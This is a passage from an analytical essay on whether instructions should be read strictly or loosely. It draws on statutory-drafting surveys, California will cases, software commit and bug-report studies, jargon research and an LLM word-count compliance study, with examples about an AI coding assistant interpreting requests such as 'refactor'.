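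The claim that the writer has thought about scope is also too broad. A list is evidence that the writer thought about the things on it. Someone who writes "don't touch the config file" may have had an assistant break that file last week, and may have given no thought to the others. How much this matters is easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the probability that the writer thought of a particular item. Suppose that writers who think of an item and want it included list it 95% of the time, and that nobody lists an item they don't want. The likelihood ratio of the omission, in favour of deliberate exclusion over an item the writer would have wanted, is

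$$\frac{1}{1-0.95c}$$

If the writer almost certainly thought of the item ($c=0.9$), the ratio is about 6.9, which turns even prior odds into an 87% chance that the writer didn't want it. If the writer probably didn't think of it ($c=0.2$), the ratio is about 1.2 and the chance is only 55%. Leaving out an item is therefore decent evidence that the writer didn't want it if the item would have been obvious to them, but almost no evidence if nobody would have foreseen it.

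Even when an omission is deliberate, its meaning depends on the kind of list. If a manager writes "you may edit the budget and the schedule", leaving out the contract suggests that the follower may not edit it. If the manager writes "don't delete the invoices or the contracts", the same reasoning implies that the follower may delete everything else, which is a dangerous conclusion to draw from a warning. So a carefully qualified instruction can give a literal-minded follower more freedom than the writer intended. The writer may also have left something out because it was too obvious to mention, or because the follower was better placed to decide.

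### Do drafters write this way?

Gluck and Bressman's survey is unusually direct evidence because they asked people who write statutes whether the assumption behind the exclusion canon is true. They interviewed 137 of about 650 congressional counsels in 2011 and 2012. About 33% said that including specific terms always or often means that unmentioned terms are excluded, and another 5% said that lists are exclusive unless the language indicates otherwise. Only 10% said that the assumption rarely or never holds. Another 13% wouldn't choose an answer, and nearly all of them commented that drafters are often sloppy, that "lists are dangerous", or that drafters forget to think through their exceptions.

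Most of the remaining respondents said they signal whether a list is exclusive, usually by adding "including" or a catch-all term when it isn't. Gluck and Bressman count this as support for the canon. It does support a version of the canon, because if a drafter always marks open lists, an unmarked list is probably closed. But the inference depends on that habit, and a follower can't assume that someone typing a quick request has it.

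Drafters also recognised the idea much more readily than they claimed to use the rule. When Gluck and Bressman asked about the canon by name, most said they didn't use it, and several said they didn't know any Latin. This supports the argument somewhat, because it suggests that drafters write exclusive lists by ordinary intuition and not because courts have taught them to. But the respondents were volunteers, mostly lawyers, and on the available data they were older and from higher-ranked law schools than other counsel. They are probably better at thinking about scope than most people who write instructions.

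Manning (2015) accepts that the findings are illuminating but argues that they don't overturn the long-standing scepticism about legislative intent. This objection has less force outside legislatures. Hundreds of legislators may vote for a text that none of them wrote, but an instruction from one person usually does have an intention behind it, and the follower can often ask what it was. Bressman and Gluck report in their second *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* article that respondents kept returning to personnel, structure and process as influences on the details of drafting. Such factors probably shape office instructions too, where an exception may come from a legal department or an old complaint.

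### Precision in one clause and silence in another

An instruction can be exact about a file name while leaving out what to do when something goes wrong. Suppose an analyst asks an AI coding assistant:

> Write a Python script that reads sales_2026.csv, drops rows where the amount is exactly 0, adds up the rest by region and saves the result as totals.csv. Use only the standard library, don't modify the input file, and keep it shortish.

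The standard library is the collection of modules that comes with Python. The clauses differ in what they ask for:

| Clause | What it calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads sales_2026.csv | Strict sense for the file name | What to do if the file is missing |
| Drops rows where the amount is exactly 0 | Strict sense: a row with 0.01 stays | Blank amounts, or "n/a" |
| Adds up the rest by region | Latitude in how to group regions | Whether "North" and "north" are one region |
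| Saves the result as totals.csv | Strict sense for the file name | Whether to overwrite an older file |
| Use only the standard library | Strict scope | Which of its modules to use |
| Don't modify the input file | Strict scope | Whether to mention errors in the file |
| Keep it shortish | Latitude | The length |

The instruction doesn't cover errors, so an assistant that follows every word still has to decide what the script does with "n/a". The script could skip those rows, stop with a message, or skip them and print a warning. Silently skipping them would produce a total that looks right but may be too low. The word "exactly" is a small clue that the analyst cares about small amounts and therefore wouldn't want the script to drop rows without reporting it, but it isn't a reason to be literal about "n/a".

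There is some evidence that how precisely one person speaks affects how precisely others interpret later statements. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* points out that people can say "Lena arrived at 9 o'clock, but she did not arrive at 9 o'clock exactly", while the reverse order sounds odd. Returning to the loose standard is apparently hard once someone has raised the exact one. Wu and Aparicio, in *Meaning adaptation in the discourse dynamics of imprecision*, tested whether people also adapt to a partner's standard. Participants discussed pictures with a chatbot that they believed was another participant. When the chatbot called a nearly empty bottle "empty", for example, participants became more willing to accept that description. They became less willing when the chatbot used words more strictly.

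The effect lasted after the dialogue, but the researchers tested this only by asking about the same object again. Their result doesn't show that an exact file name makes a request strict about error handling. If an analyst has been exact about sales figures all afternoon, the assistant has reason to be careful with the next sales figure, but much less reason to take everything else literally.

### The same requirement in different words

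A further question with AI systems is whether a model will follow a tight instruction. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models from seven providers 100 short tasks, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Between versions of a task, they changed only how the instruction expressed that length. Each model answered each version three times, and a program counted the words. Two Gemini models gave very short answers almost regardless of the required length, so the main results cover the other eleven.

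| Wording, where N is the required number | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

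In a second round, "Use no word count except N" scored lowest, at 18.7% compared with 49.2% for the plain requirement. For a five-word target, GPT-5.5 met the plain requirement with "Gold's chemical symbol is Au", but answered only "Au" when given the "except" wording.

Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because the double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain requirement. In a comparison of nine models, Zhan and colleagues also found that "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which contains no negative, scored 36.7%, against 54.9% for the plain version. They attribute the differences to length, the position of the number, and negative phrasing. Their figures also fit a simpler pattern. Every wording that contained "exactly N words" came within 7 percentage points of the plain requirement, and all the others fell short of it by more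 than 8. The phrase may help because it is familiar to the models, but the experiment didn't vary it on its own.

The results were similar for other countable requirements. Six models used a given keyword exactly once in 77.4% of answers when the instruction required it, 55.3% when it prohibited any other number of uses, and 44.3% when it told them to avoid any other number. The gap was smaller for a looser requirement of 8 to 12 words (89.4%, 85.8% and 80.6%). But models do not always comply less when told to avoid something. When asked for JSON, a strict format for structured text, they complied most often with the "avoid" version (20.6%, against 13.1% for the plain requirement).

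Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether the wordings required exactly N words. For every wording they checked, at least 90% of the judgments were yes. All five people said yes to both the plain requirement and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower for the second. So a wording can be clear to people and still make a model less likely to comply.

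This study measures compliance, not what the models thought the writer wanted. A model that writes six words instead of five may have taken the number as approximate, or may have understood that it was exact and miscounted. The size of the errors suggests that, in at least some cases, the models failed to control length. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", answers missed by almost three words on average, compared with 0.71 for the plain requirement. The targets were between 5 and 12 words, so three words is a large error even if the number was taken as approximate. To measure inferred intent, researchers would need tasks in which the literal instruction and the writer's likely wishes call for different answers, such as an eight-word limit that forces the model to leave out a safety warning.

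## Technical terms and experts who use them loosely

A technical term has a fixed meaning in its field, so it can make an instruction precise without a word such as "exactly". To programmers, refactoring means changing a program's structure without changing its behavior. Strictly speaking, someone who asks an assistant to refactor a function is asking for one that returns the same results as before, even where those results are wrong.

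The case for taking a technical term strictly depends on what else the writer could have said. "Clean up" and "rewrite" are as easy to type as "refactor", but neither implies that the behaviour must stay the same. A programmer who chose "refactor" may well have wanted to include that requirement. A term with no plainer alternative, such as "unused imports", is much weaker evidence that the writer meant it strictly.

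### Three people who write "refactor"

Three kinds of people could send the instruction "refactor this function". A strict programmer means the textbook sense, perhaps because other parts of the program depend on what the function returns. A loose expert knows the textbook definition but uses "refactor" for any improvement to existing code, and would be annoyed to get back a tidier function with an obvious bug still in it. A newcomer picked up the word from colleagues and thinks it means something like "make this better".

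Some invented numbers show how much the word is worth. Suppose the function has an obvious bug, and that of the people who might hand it over, 30% are strict programmers, 50% are loose experts and 20% are newcomers. Suppose also that 80% of the strict programmers would use the word "refactor", compared with 40% of the loose experts and 20% of the newcomers. Then

$$P(\text{strict}\mid\text{"refactor"})=\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.4+0.2\times 0.2}=0.5$$

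The word raises the probability of the strict sense from 30% to 50%. If the assistant then learns that the writer has twenty years' experience, it can rule out the newcomers, but the probability rises only to 0.24/0.44, or about 55%. This assumes that strict programmers and loose experts are equally likely to have that much experience. Expertise is much better evidence that someone knows the definition than that they are sticking to it.

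### Using a word without knowing its definition

It is tempting to say that the newcomer simply means something else by "refactor". Two famous arguments in the philosophy of language suggest otherwise.

Hilary Putnam admitted, in a remark that deRosset quotes, that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he said "elm", the word applied to elms and not to beeches. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", Putnam attacks two traditional assumptions that make this puzzling: that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a term's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the term is true of. Together, these assumptions imply that the contents of Putnam's head should settle which trees "elm" applies to, but they don't, because his concepts of the two trees are the same.

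Sacramento State's *Putnam* describes a similar case, in which a man on Earth and his double on an imaginary Twin Earth are in the same psychological state when they say "aluminum". The man's word applies to aluminium and his double's to molybdenum, because their communities use the word for different metals.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, suggests that in every community, only some speakers know the criteria for applying certain terms. Everyone else can use those terms because they can rely on the speakers who know the criteria. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour.

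Tyler Burge's 1979 essay "Individualism and the Mental" applies a similar idea to beliefs. A man asks his doctor whether he has arthritis in his thigh. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* recounts, the doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and the man gives up his view and asks what might be wrong instead. Burge then imagines the same man, unchanged internally, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider class of ailments. In McKinsey's restatement, the actual man believes he has arthritis in his thigh until the doctor corrects him, while the imagined man has no beliefs about arthritis at all. Only the man's surroundings differ, so Burge concludes that what a person believes depends partly on how other people speak.

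McKinsey questions whether the case shows this. Philosophers who reject Burge's conclusion can also say that the man has his own concept of arthritis, under which his statement is true. Burge's view implies that the newcomer who writes "refactor" has unknowingly asked for unchanged behaviour, while his critics' view implies that the request was vaguer. An assistant doesn't need to settle the dispute, because neither view determines what the newcomer wants done.

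Suppose Burge's patient had said, "Please give me something for the arthritis in my thigh." On Burge's view, he has asked the doctor to treat a condition that nobody can have. The doctor can still see that the patient wants the pain to stop. The patient's response to being corrected supports this, since he stops calling the pain arthritis but still complains of it.

Not knowing a definition doesn't always mean that the writer wants to give latitude, however. Imagine a homeowner who can't tell an elm from a beech, and who orders "twenty elm saplings" because a landscape architect recommended elms. This customer wants whatever the experts call an elm, and a nursery that sent beeches would have got the order wrong. A useful test is to imagine explaining the term to the writer. The homeowner would leave the order as it was, whereas the patient would rephrase his request. (Courts meet the same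 difficulty when laypeople use legal terms in their wills.)

### How exact are programmers?

Software is a good place to test whether experts use their terms exactly, because programmers record both what they said and what they did. Each set of changes they save to a project's history, called a commit, has a short message describing it. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, 2009) compared these messages with the code for four developers who should know what "refactoring" means as well as anyone, since they mainly maintained the refactoring tools in Eclipse, a program for writing software.

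The researchers searched 2,788 commit messages for 13 keywords associated with refactoring, and about 10% of the messages matched. A third party drew 20 commits with a keyword and 20 without. Two of the researchers then examined the code changes without knowing which group each commit came from.

| What the developer changed | Keyword in the message | No keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only (pure refactoring) | 6 | 0 |
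| Structure and behaviour | 5 | 6 |
| Behaviour only | 8 | 11 |
| Only whitespace or comments | 1 | 3 |

Of the 20 commits with a keyword, only six contained just refactoring, and nine contained none. The commits without a keyword contained more individual refactorings, 112 compared with 63. Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that commit messages are unreliable indicators of refactoring.

The keywords were still informative about pure refactoring. About 10% of commit messages had a keyword, and 30% of those commits were pure refactoring. None of the 20 sampled commits without a keyword were, so pure refactoring made up roughly 3% of all commits. On these figures, all pure refactoring had a keyword, compared with about 7% of other commits, a likelihood ratio of about 14. The probability of pure refactoring after seeing a keyword is only 30% because pure refactoring is so rare. The ratio is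 a very rough estimate because the sample is so small. If one of the 20 commits without a keyword had been pure refactoring, the ratio would have been about 5.

The mismatches are also weaker evidence of loose speech than they seem. Most of the keywords aren't technical terms. *Toward the Automatic Classification of Self-Affirmed Refactoring* (2020) includes "remove", "import" and "move" among its 13 terms. One common cause of false matches was that developers copied bug report titles containing a keyword into their messages. The messages for the five mixed commits may have been accurate, since a developer who writes "renamed the parser class" isn't claiming that this was the only change.

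Later research suggests that labels are somewhat more reliable. *How We Refactor and How We Document it* (2020) used an automatic tool to detect refactoring, and found a significant association between refactoring and a set of 230 phrases in commit messages. The researchers didn't check whether developers had performed the specific operations they named, so the result is evidence that developers who mention refactoring have usually done some, but not that they use the terms for particular operations correctly.

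Developers also refactor without mentioning it. Chen and Hayashi (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection*, studied refactorings that are visible only when several commits are combined, and found that about 20% of the commit messages explicitly suggested them. *State of Refactoring Adoption* (2023) notes that developers describe the same activity in many ways. So writing "clean up" instead of "refactor" is little evidence that a programmer would accept a change in the code's behaviour.

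### Bug reports that don't report bugs

Issue reports are more like instructions than commit messages are, because they ask developers to do something rather than describe finished work. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, compared the category of each of 7,401 issue reports from five open-source Java projects with the work developers did to resolve it. One researcher classified all the reports by a fixed set of rules, and another independently checked every report that seemed to be in the wrong category.

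By these rules, 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were something else. Improvements to existing features made up 9.0%, documentation 5.1%, new features 3.9% and refactoring 2.8%, with the other 13.0% in a mixed category. Across all types of report, 42.6% had the wrong label.

Experts weren't responsible for all of these errors. Herzig and colleagues suspect the main cause is a difference in perspective, since users file many of the reports and tend to call any problem a bug. Many issue trackers also set the type to "bug" by default, and developers have little reason to correct it once they have fixed the problem. A default label that the writer left unchanged is very weak evidence of what the writer meant.

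The accuracy of the "feature request" label varied with the other categories available. In the three projects that used the Jira tracker, which offered several categories, at most 9% of "feature requests" were something else. In the two that used Bugzilla, 57% and 60% were. Bugzilla offered fewer categories, so people had to file anything that wasn't a bug as a feature request. There were few feature requests overall and the projects differed in other ways, but the gap fits the idea that a term is better evidence of what the writer meant when the writer could easily have chosen another.

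Some of the 33.8% comes from disagreement about what a bug is. Someone filed a bug report because the program Jackrabbit could use too much memory when fetching large amounts of data. Herzig and colleagues reclassified it as an improvement request, because the program worked and developers only made it more efficient. Many developers would call that a bug. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that developers define the word differently, so "bug" may have no single strict sense for someone following an instruction to adopt.

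### Asking for refactoring and expecting a bug fix

Suppose a programmer has spent the morning complaining that a function for adding up unpaid invoices overstates the total because it includes cancelled ones. The programmer then tells an AI coding assistant, "refactor this function". In the strict sense, refactoring changes how code is structured but not what it does, so the new version should still include the cancelled invoices, which is almost certainly not what the programmer wants.

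The complaint about the totals can easily outweigh the technical term. In the earlier example, the strict sense had a probability of 50%. If 5% of the people who want the behaviour unchanged would have complained about the totals beforehand, compared with 50% of those who want the bug fixed, the likelihood ratio is one tenth and the probability of the strict sense falls to about 9%.

A programmer who uses "refactor" loosely enough to include fixing one known bug probably still expects the function to behave as before in every other respect. The assistant may notice that the function also rounds half-pennies in an unusual way, but complaints about cancelled invoices are no evidence that the programmer wants different rounding. The assistant can take "refactor" as permission to fix the invoice bug but not to change the rounding.

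Programmers often refactor while adding a feature or fixing a bug, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues call "floss refactoring". After adjusting for how few commit messages had a keyword, they estimate that 30% of commits were of this kind, compared with 3% for pure refactoring. These figures describe programmers' own work, though. Someone who delegates refactoring may want it kept separate from other changes, because it is easier to check if every output should be the same as before.

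### Jargon and status

People also use technical terms to make an impression. Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) studied whether low status makes people use more jargon. They define jargon more narrowly than most people do, as expressions particular to a group that have a more accessible alternative.

*People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes an experiment in which MBA students entered a competition to pitch a start-up. They chose between a description full of phrases such as "obtain a first mover advantage" and an equivalent in plain English. Of the students who believed they were competing against recent graduates who had already started companies, 41% chose the jargon, compared with 29% of those who believed their competitors were undergraduates.

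In another experiment, participants played an academic answering questions about their research in an online chat. Their notes gave both technical terms and plain equivalents, such as "bi-pedal locomotion" and "two legged walking movements". Those playing a little-respected researcher at a small community college used significantly more of the technical terms than those playing a well-respected one at an Ivy League university. Other participants chose between two titles for a talk. Those in the low-status role chose jargon more often, and they also reported thinking more about how the audience would judge them, which could explain their choice.

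According to Columbia Business School, the research included seven experiments with more than 2,600 participants and an analysis of 64,000 thesis titles, which contained more jargon at lower-ranked universities. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) reports a similar pattern in the titles of conference posters, where jargon was related both to the status of the authors' institution and to an author's rank among the co-authors.

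The pitch experiment weakens the argument that someone who passes over a plain word must want the exact sense of the technical one. The students who chose jargon also passed over plain words, but they gained no exactness because the two descriptions meant the same thing. Suppose that 90% of writers who need the exact sense of a term use it (an invented figure), and that other writers use it as often as the students chose jargon. The likelihood ratio is then 3.1 if those other writers behave like the high-status students and 2.2 if they behave like the low-status ones. Status makes some difference, but the bigger problem is that even among the high-status students, 29% chose jargon.

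These results apply only partly to instructions. The participants were trying to impress judges or an audience, which probably matters less to a manager giving work to an assistant. "Refactor" also differs from "first mover advantage" because its plain alternatives leave out something a programmer may need. The experiments are more relevant to requests like "utilise existing assets", where "use what we have" would work equally well.

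### What an insider can recover

Someone who still wants to rely on technical terms can reply that loose use follows conventions. People who work together develop a shared sense of what "refactor" or "bug" covers, and an insider who knows it can often tell what was meant. Murphy-Hill and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes code that she knows will never run. She may legitimately call this refactoring, although to an outsider she appears to be removing a feature.

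The bug reports also support this reply. One user filed a bug report saying that a program called Tomcat ignored a setting. The developers resolved it by correcting the spelling of the setting's name in the documentation, without changing the code. Another report came with a patch that added a new interface. A developer rejected the patch and restructured part of the code instead. In both cases the developers worked out what was needed even though the label was wrong. But Herzig and colleagues included only reports that developers had marked as fixed, so their sample can't show how often a wrong label led developers to misunderstand or reject a request.

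Ratzinger, who devised the 13-keyword method, reported that it classified 95.5% of changes correctly in two other projects. He later told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that he had chosen the keywords to suit those projects. Local knowledge of the projects may partly explain why the method worked better for him. The comparison is loose because his accuracy figure also counts changes correctly classified as not refactoring, which may have been most of the sample.

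An AI assistant new to a project doesn't know these conventions, but it can learn some of them from the project's history. If the same programmer's earlier "refactoring" commits regularly include bug fixes, the programmer probably uses the word loosely. Vague phrases are hard to interpret even with that history. *Refactoring Documentation* gives the example of "fixed a problem", which could refer to almost any anomaly.

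The same source notes that developers tend to use standard names for particular operations, such as "extract method", which means moving part of a function into a new function. These names are probably better evidence than "refactor" that the term was meant strictly. A programmer might say "refactor" for any improvement to the code, but would have little reason to say "extract method" unless they wanted that specific change.

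## Technical words written by laypeople: the rule for wills

Courts regularly have to interpret technical terms that a writer may not have understood, and in disputes over wills the writer is no longer alive to explain them. Under section 21122 of the California Probate Code, a court gives technical words their technical meaning unless the context clearly indicates otherwise or "it satisfactorily appears" that the writer drew up the document alone and did not know the technical meaning.

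The rule predates section 21122, where it now appears. In a case about the word "stock", the California Court of Appeal (1931) quoted it in almost its present form from section 1327 of the Civil Code. It then became section 106 of the Probate Code, which most of the cases below cite. Section 21122, enacted in 1994, extended it from wills to trusts and other documents, according to the California Law Revision Commission's *Text of Comments to Sections Affected by 2002 Commission Recommendations* (2002).

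Section 21122 treats a newcomer who writes "refactor" differently from an expert who uses the word loosely. The newcomer comes under the second exception if they drafted the document alone. The expert knows the technical sense, so only the context can justify a loose reading. If the newcomer had help with the drafting, again only the context can justify a loose reading, however little the newcomer understood.

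The section also provides that nobody needs technical words to make a valid gift. That supports the default a little, since a writer who used a technical term could have used plain words instead. But many laypeople probably don't know this and may think a will has to sound legal.

### Furniture or securities?

The second exception does not cover every will drafted without a lawyer. In *Estate of Graham* (1957), the California Supreme Court held that the exception did not apply but still adopted the loose reading.

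Josephine Graham died leaving land and buildings worth $40,000, stocks and bonds worth about $117,650, and home furnishings worth $125. Her will put most of this in trust for her brother. After his death, her friend Jean Fitzgerald was to receive $2,000 and "any part of the personal property she may desire", and the Salvation Army would get the rest. In law, personal property is everything except real property, which is roughly land and buildings. Fitzgerald said she could therefore take the stocks and bonds. The Salvation Army said she could choose only from the home furnishings.

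The trial court found that no lawyer had drafted the will. But a friend of Fitzgerald's had apparently typed it, on a typewriter in Fitzgerald's home, so nobody could show that Graham had drawn it up alone. Nobody could show that she didn't know the legal meaning of "personal property", either. She was an intelligent woman who knew what she owned, and lawyers had drafted two earlier wills for her. The Supreme Court agreed with Fitzgerald that the evidence was not enough to meet the second exception.

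Fitzgerald lost because of the context. Graham had listed the $2,000 separately, as if "personal property" didn't include money. "Any part she may desire" suits old furniture better than valuable securities, because a person might not want all the furniture. Fitzgerald was also the trustee, with power to sell everything except the house. On her reading, she could have sold the other land, turned nearly the whole estate into personal property and taken it all, leaving the Salvation Army with very little. This last point is the most persuasive, because it is hard to see why Graham would have named the charity if she meant that. None of the three points depends on Graham's knowledge of law, so they would be equally good evidence that a legal expert had used the term loosely.

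### An "executrix" who might inherit

Peggy Karkeet died in 1958 with no known relatives. She left about $7,000 and a handwritten note authorising her friend Leah Selix "to act as executrix" of her property and bank accounts, "without bond or order of Court". An executrix carries out a will, but the role doesn't entitle her to inherit, and the note didn't say who should. The State of California claimed the money, as it can when someone dies without heirs.

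Selix offered witnesses to show that Karkeet had treated her like a sister, had talked of making a will for her, and believed that an executrix owned the estate once she had paid the debts. The trial judge thought the will was clear and refused to hear them, but awarded Selix the estate on the wording alone. The California Supreme Court, in *Estate of Karkeet* (1961), found this reading reasonable, since Karkeet would hardly have written a will to leave everything to the state, but thought that reasonable people could also read the note differently. It reversed the judgment and sent the case back so that the trial court could hear Selix's witnesses and the state could answer them.

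The justices described Karkeet as "presumed to be unfamiliar" with the strict meaning of "executrix", and said that such a person's mere use of a technical term may make a will ambiguous. This is more generous than the statute, which requires that the writer's ignorance "satisfactorily appear". The fact that Karkeet wrote the note herself got Selix a hearing but was not enough to win her the case.

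Even when a court hears evidence that a layperson misunderstood a technical word, it may not adopt the lay meaning. In *Estate of Fries*, a woman had filled in a printed will form that named her husband as executor and left nothing to anyone. An appeal court ruled that he could give evidence that she thought an executor received the whole estate. The testimony at the second hearing conflicted, and the trial court treated her as having made no gifts. According to Justia's *Estate of Fries*, half the estate went to the husband, and her sister, brother and niece shared the other half.

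The California Court of Appeal (1933) applied the second exception on stronger evidence. Harriet Fuller's handwritten will left her adopted daughter all the money, stocks and real estate "that stands in my name". Her stock, worth $24,000, was registered in the daughter's name as trustee, under a trust that Fuller had already revoked. On a strict reading, the will would have covered only $10 worth of belongings. The court accepted evidence that Fuller didn't know the technical sense of her words and meant to cover everything she owned.

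Sometimes the will itself shows whether its writer knew a word's technical meaning. Concha Kime listed her home, its contents and her car on a printed form that had no obvious place for gifts, then appointed a friend as "Executris". In *Kime v. Barnard* (1983), the California Court of Appeal mentioned the misspelling and the absence of a lawyer when it concluded that she didn't know the technical meaning. The court allowed witnesses to report what she had said about her property and upheld the will as a gift to the friend.

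### When a lawyer chose the words

The California Supreme Court's *Estate of Northcutt* (1940) concerned the same phrase as Graham's will, but a lawyer had written it. Carrie Northcutt's will directed her executor to sell "all my personal property" and divide it between her sister and a nephew. She had $7,250.75 in the bank, and furniture and personal effects worth about $200. The lawyer, Forest Smith, was also the will's executor and trustee. He argued that nobody can sell money in a bank account, so Northcutt couldn't have meant to include it.

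The man who had chosen the words made a respectable argument from context, but the court rejected it. The court presumed that a lawyer had used legal terms in their legal sense, so "personal property" included the money. It quoted an earlier decision that this presumption is "all but conclusive" when a lawyer of unquestioned experience and competence drafted the will.

The contrast with Graham isn't a clean test, however, because the rest of Northcutt's will favoured the technical sense, whereas the rest of Graham's favoured the loose one. Smith's reading would have left the bank money without a named beneficiary, and a second nephew, whom Northcutt had deliberately left out, could eventually have claimed a share. In both cases the Supreme Court also upheld a trial court's reading that it considered reasonable.

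In *Estate of Hampton* (1968), the California Court of Appeal gave the phrase "all my personal belongings" its technical sense, which was the narrow one. A lawyer had used the phrase, with some exceptions, to describe what the testator's niece should receive. She claimed securities as well, but the judges, without hearing outside evidence, took the phrase to mean movable things that someone can identify and hand over. That gave her $320 worth of jewellery and personal effects, besides $30,000 that the will set aside for her children's education. In the same year, as the judges in *Kime* recount, the state's Supreme Court ruled in *Estate of Russell* that a court can't tell whether a will is clear until it has considered the circumstances in which the testator made it.

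A lawyer's wording is good evidence of what the lawyer knew, but the client may have wanted something else. Quimbee's *Estate of Taff* describes a woman who told her lawyer to leave the rest of her estate to her own blood relatives if her sister died first. He wrote "my heirs". According to LexPlug's *Estate of Taff*, the court used her instructions to him and a letter to her sister to decide what the phrase meant. This evidence of what she wanted overcame the presumption.

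### A default and two ways to rebut it

Section 21122 makes the technical sense the default, so whoever wants the loose reading bears the burden of rebutting it. That person usually stands to gain from the loose reading and so has a strong reason to look for evidence.

Some invented numbers show why the drafter matters so much. Suppose a will gives away "personal property", and the writer is equally likely to have meant everything except land or only household goods. A lawyer who meant everything except land would use the phrase 50% of the time, and one who meant only household goods would use it 2% of the time. For a layperson, the figures are 30% and 20%. If the drafter is unknown and equally likely to be a lawyer or a layperson, the averages are 40% and 11%. Now suppose the rest of the will contains a clue that is four times as likely if the writer meant only household goods.

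| Drafter | Probability of the technical sense from the phrase alone | After the clue |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 96% | 86% |
| Layperson | 60% | 27% |
| Unknown | 78% | 48% |

The same clue reverses the conclusion if a layperson wrote the will, but barely changes it if a lawyer did. A reader who doesn't know who drafted the will should find the two readings almost equally likely.

A court might keep the technical sense even at 27%, because section 21122 requires the context to show the contrary "clearly". This makes sense if courts want something besides the most probable reading, such as predictability, which lawyers need to draft reliably. In a footnote on older English law, the judges in *Kime* quote a defence of strictness which held that "the intentions of twenty testators every week should fail of effect" rather than have courts depart from the rules that protect title to property.

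Public policy can also support the technical sense. In *Wells Fargo Bank v. Huse* (1976), the California Court of Appeal had to decide whether "lawful issue" in a trust included two children whom the founder's grandson had adopted years after her death. The court held that it did, partly because state policy treated adopted and biological children equally, and partly because a testator "is bound to know" the statutes. That second principle applies whether or not the writer actually knew the statutes, so it is weak evidence of what the founder had in mind.

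Courts have even departed from exact figures. In *Estate of Akeley*, a woman who wrote her own will left "25 per cent" of the remainder of her estate to each of three charities, and the state claimed the other quarter. The California Supreme Court upheld a decision to divide the whole remainder equally among the charities. The decision is better explained by her probable mistake in arithmetic than by her inexperience with legal terms, since "25 per cent" isn't legal jargon. The court corrected the will because it was implausible that she wanted to leave a quarter to the state.

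### Complaints written without a lawyer

American federal courts also make allowances for people who sue without a lawyer. In the leading case, *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), a lower court had dismissed a prisoner's complaint without letting him present evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held the complaint, "however inartfully pleaded", to less stringent standards than a lawyer's, and ruled that he should have the chance to support it. By 1980 the Court was calling this approach settled law.

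This allowance is easier to get than the second exception for wills. The prisoner qualified because he had written the complaint without a lawyer, and he didn't have to prove that he misunderstood a particular term. But he gained less, because the ruling only let his case continue. If a judge reads a weak complaint too generously, later evidence can expose the mistake, whereas a judge who misreads a will may give the estate to the wrong person.

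Courts can also let the writer try again. In *Giles v. Felker* (2014), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California stated the rule that before dismissing a complaint by someone without a lawyer, a court should tell them what is wrong with it and let them amend it, unless no amendment could help.

### When the writer can still answer

In a dispute over a will, nobody can ask the writer what they meant, which is the biggest difference between a will and an instruction from a living person. An AI system that doesn't know whether a user means "refactor" strictly can ask. The user can also correct the result, which Karkeet could not do.

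A court interpreting a will can hear from friends and relatives, find out who typed the document and compare accounts under questioning, while someone following an instruction often has only the text. The text may still indicate who wrote it. In *Fuller v. Fuller* (1964), the California Court of Appeal interpreted the will of a man who had died in 1905. The judges found it "quite obvious" from the language that a lawyer had drafted the will, so they read "heirs" in its technical sense, which allowed two of his sons' widows to inherit. Such an inference can be wrong because laypeople imitate legal language, just as newcomers to programming pick up its terms.

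An assistant with access to earlier messages can use them as evidence of what a user means by a word, and more freely than courts could use a testator's remarks. For many years, section 105 of the Probate Code barred courts from considering a testator's spoken statements about their intentions, and judges worked around it by admitting remarks that showed what the testator thought a word meant. No such rule stops an assistant from considering that a user said an hour ago, "I call any tidying up refactoring." The assistant also doesn't have to weigh the accounts of rival heirs, who each have a reason to remember the conversation differently.

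These differences make it harder to justify a strong default for the technical sense. A programmer's request rarely affects anyone's title to land, and nobody argues to the assistant for the loose reading. If the assistant uses the technical sense unless the user objects, it will fail newcomers most often, because they don't know there is anything to object to.

Asking "Do you mean refactoring in the strict sense?" wouldn't help a newcomer either. In the invoice example, the assistant would do better to ask about the result: "Should the total still include cancelled invoices?" The user can answer that without knowing the definition.

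## Casual and formal style

Style affects a whole instruction, while a number, an exclusion or a technical term affects only one part of it. According to the proposal, someone who writes "hey can u sort the invoices" should accept more initiative than someone who writes "Please sort the invoices by date of receipt." That seems plausible, but the second request is also more exact, so comparing the two doesn't show whether style itself matters.

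Linguists call a way of speaking or writing that fits a situation, from casual to formal, a register. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, define both ends of the range by features of the text. Formal wording has complete sentences, standard punctuation, and no slang or contractions. Casual wording has informal words, contractions, shorthand, lower-case typing or loose punctuation. Neither definition mentions how exact the content is, and all four combinations are easy to write:

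| | Exact | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | pls delete ONLY the tmp folder | can u tidy my files up a bit |
| Formal | Please delete the folder named "tmp" and retain all others. | I should be grateful if you would bring my files into better order. |

Both exact requests let the follower delete one folder, while the two vague ones leave nearly everything to the follower's judgment. Formal wording does not make the vague request any stricter.

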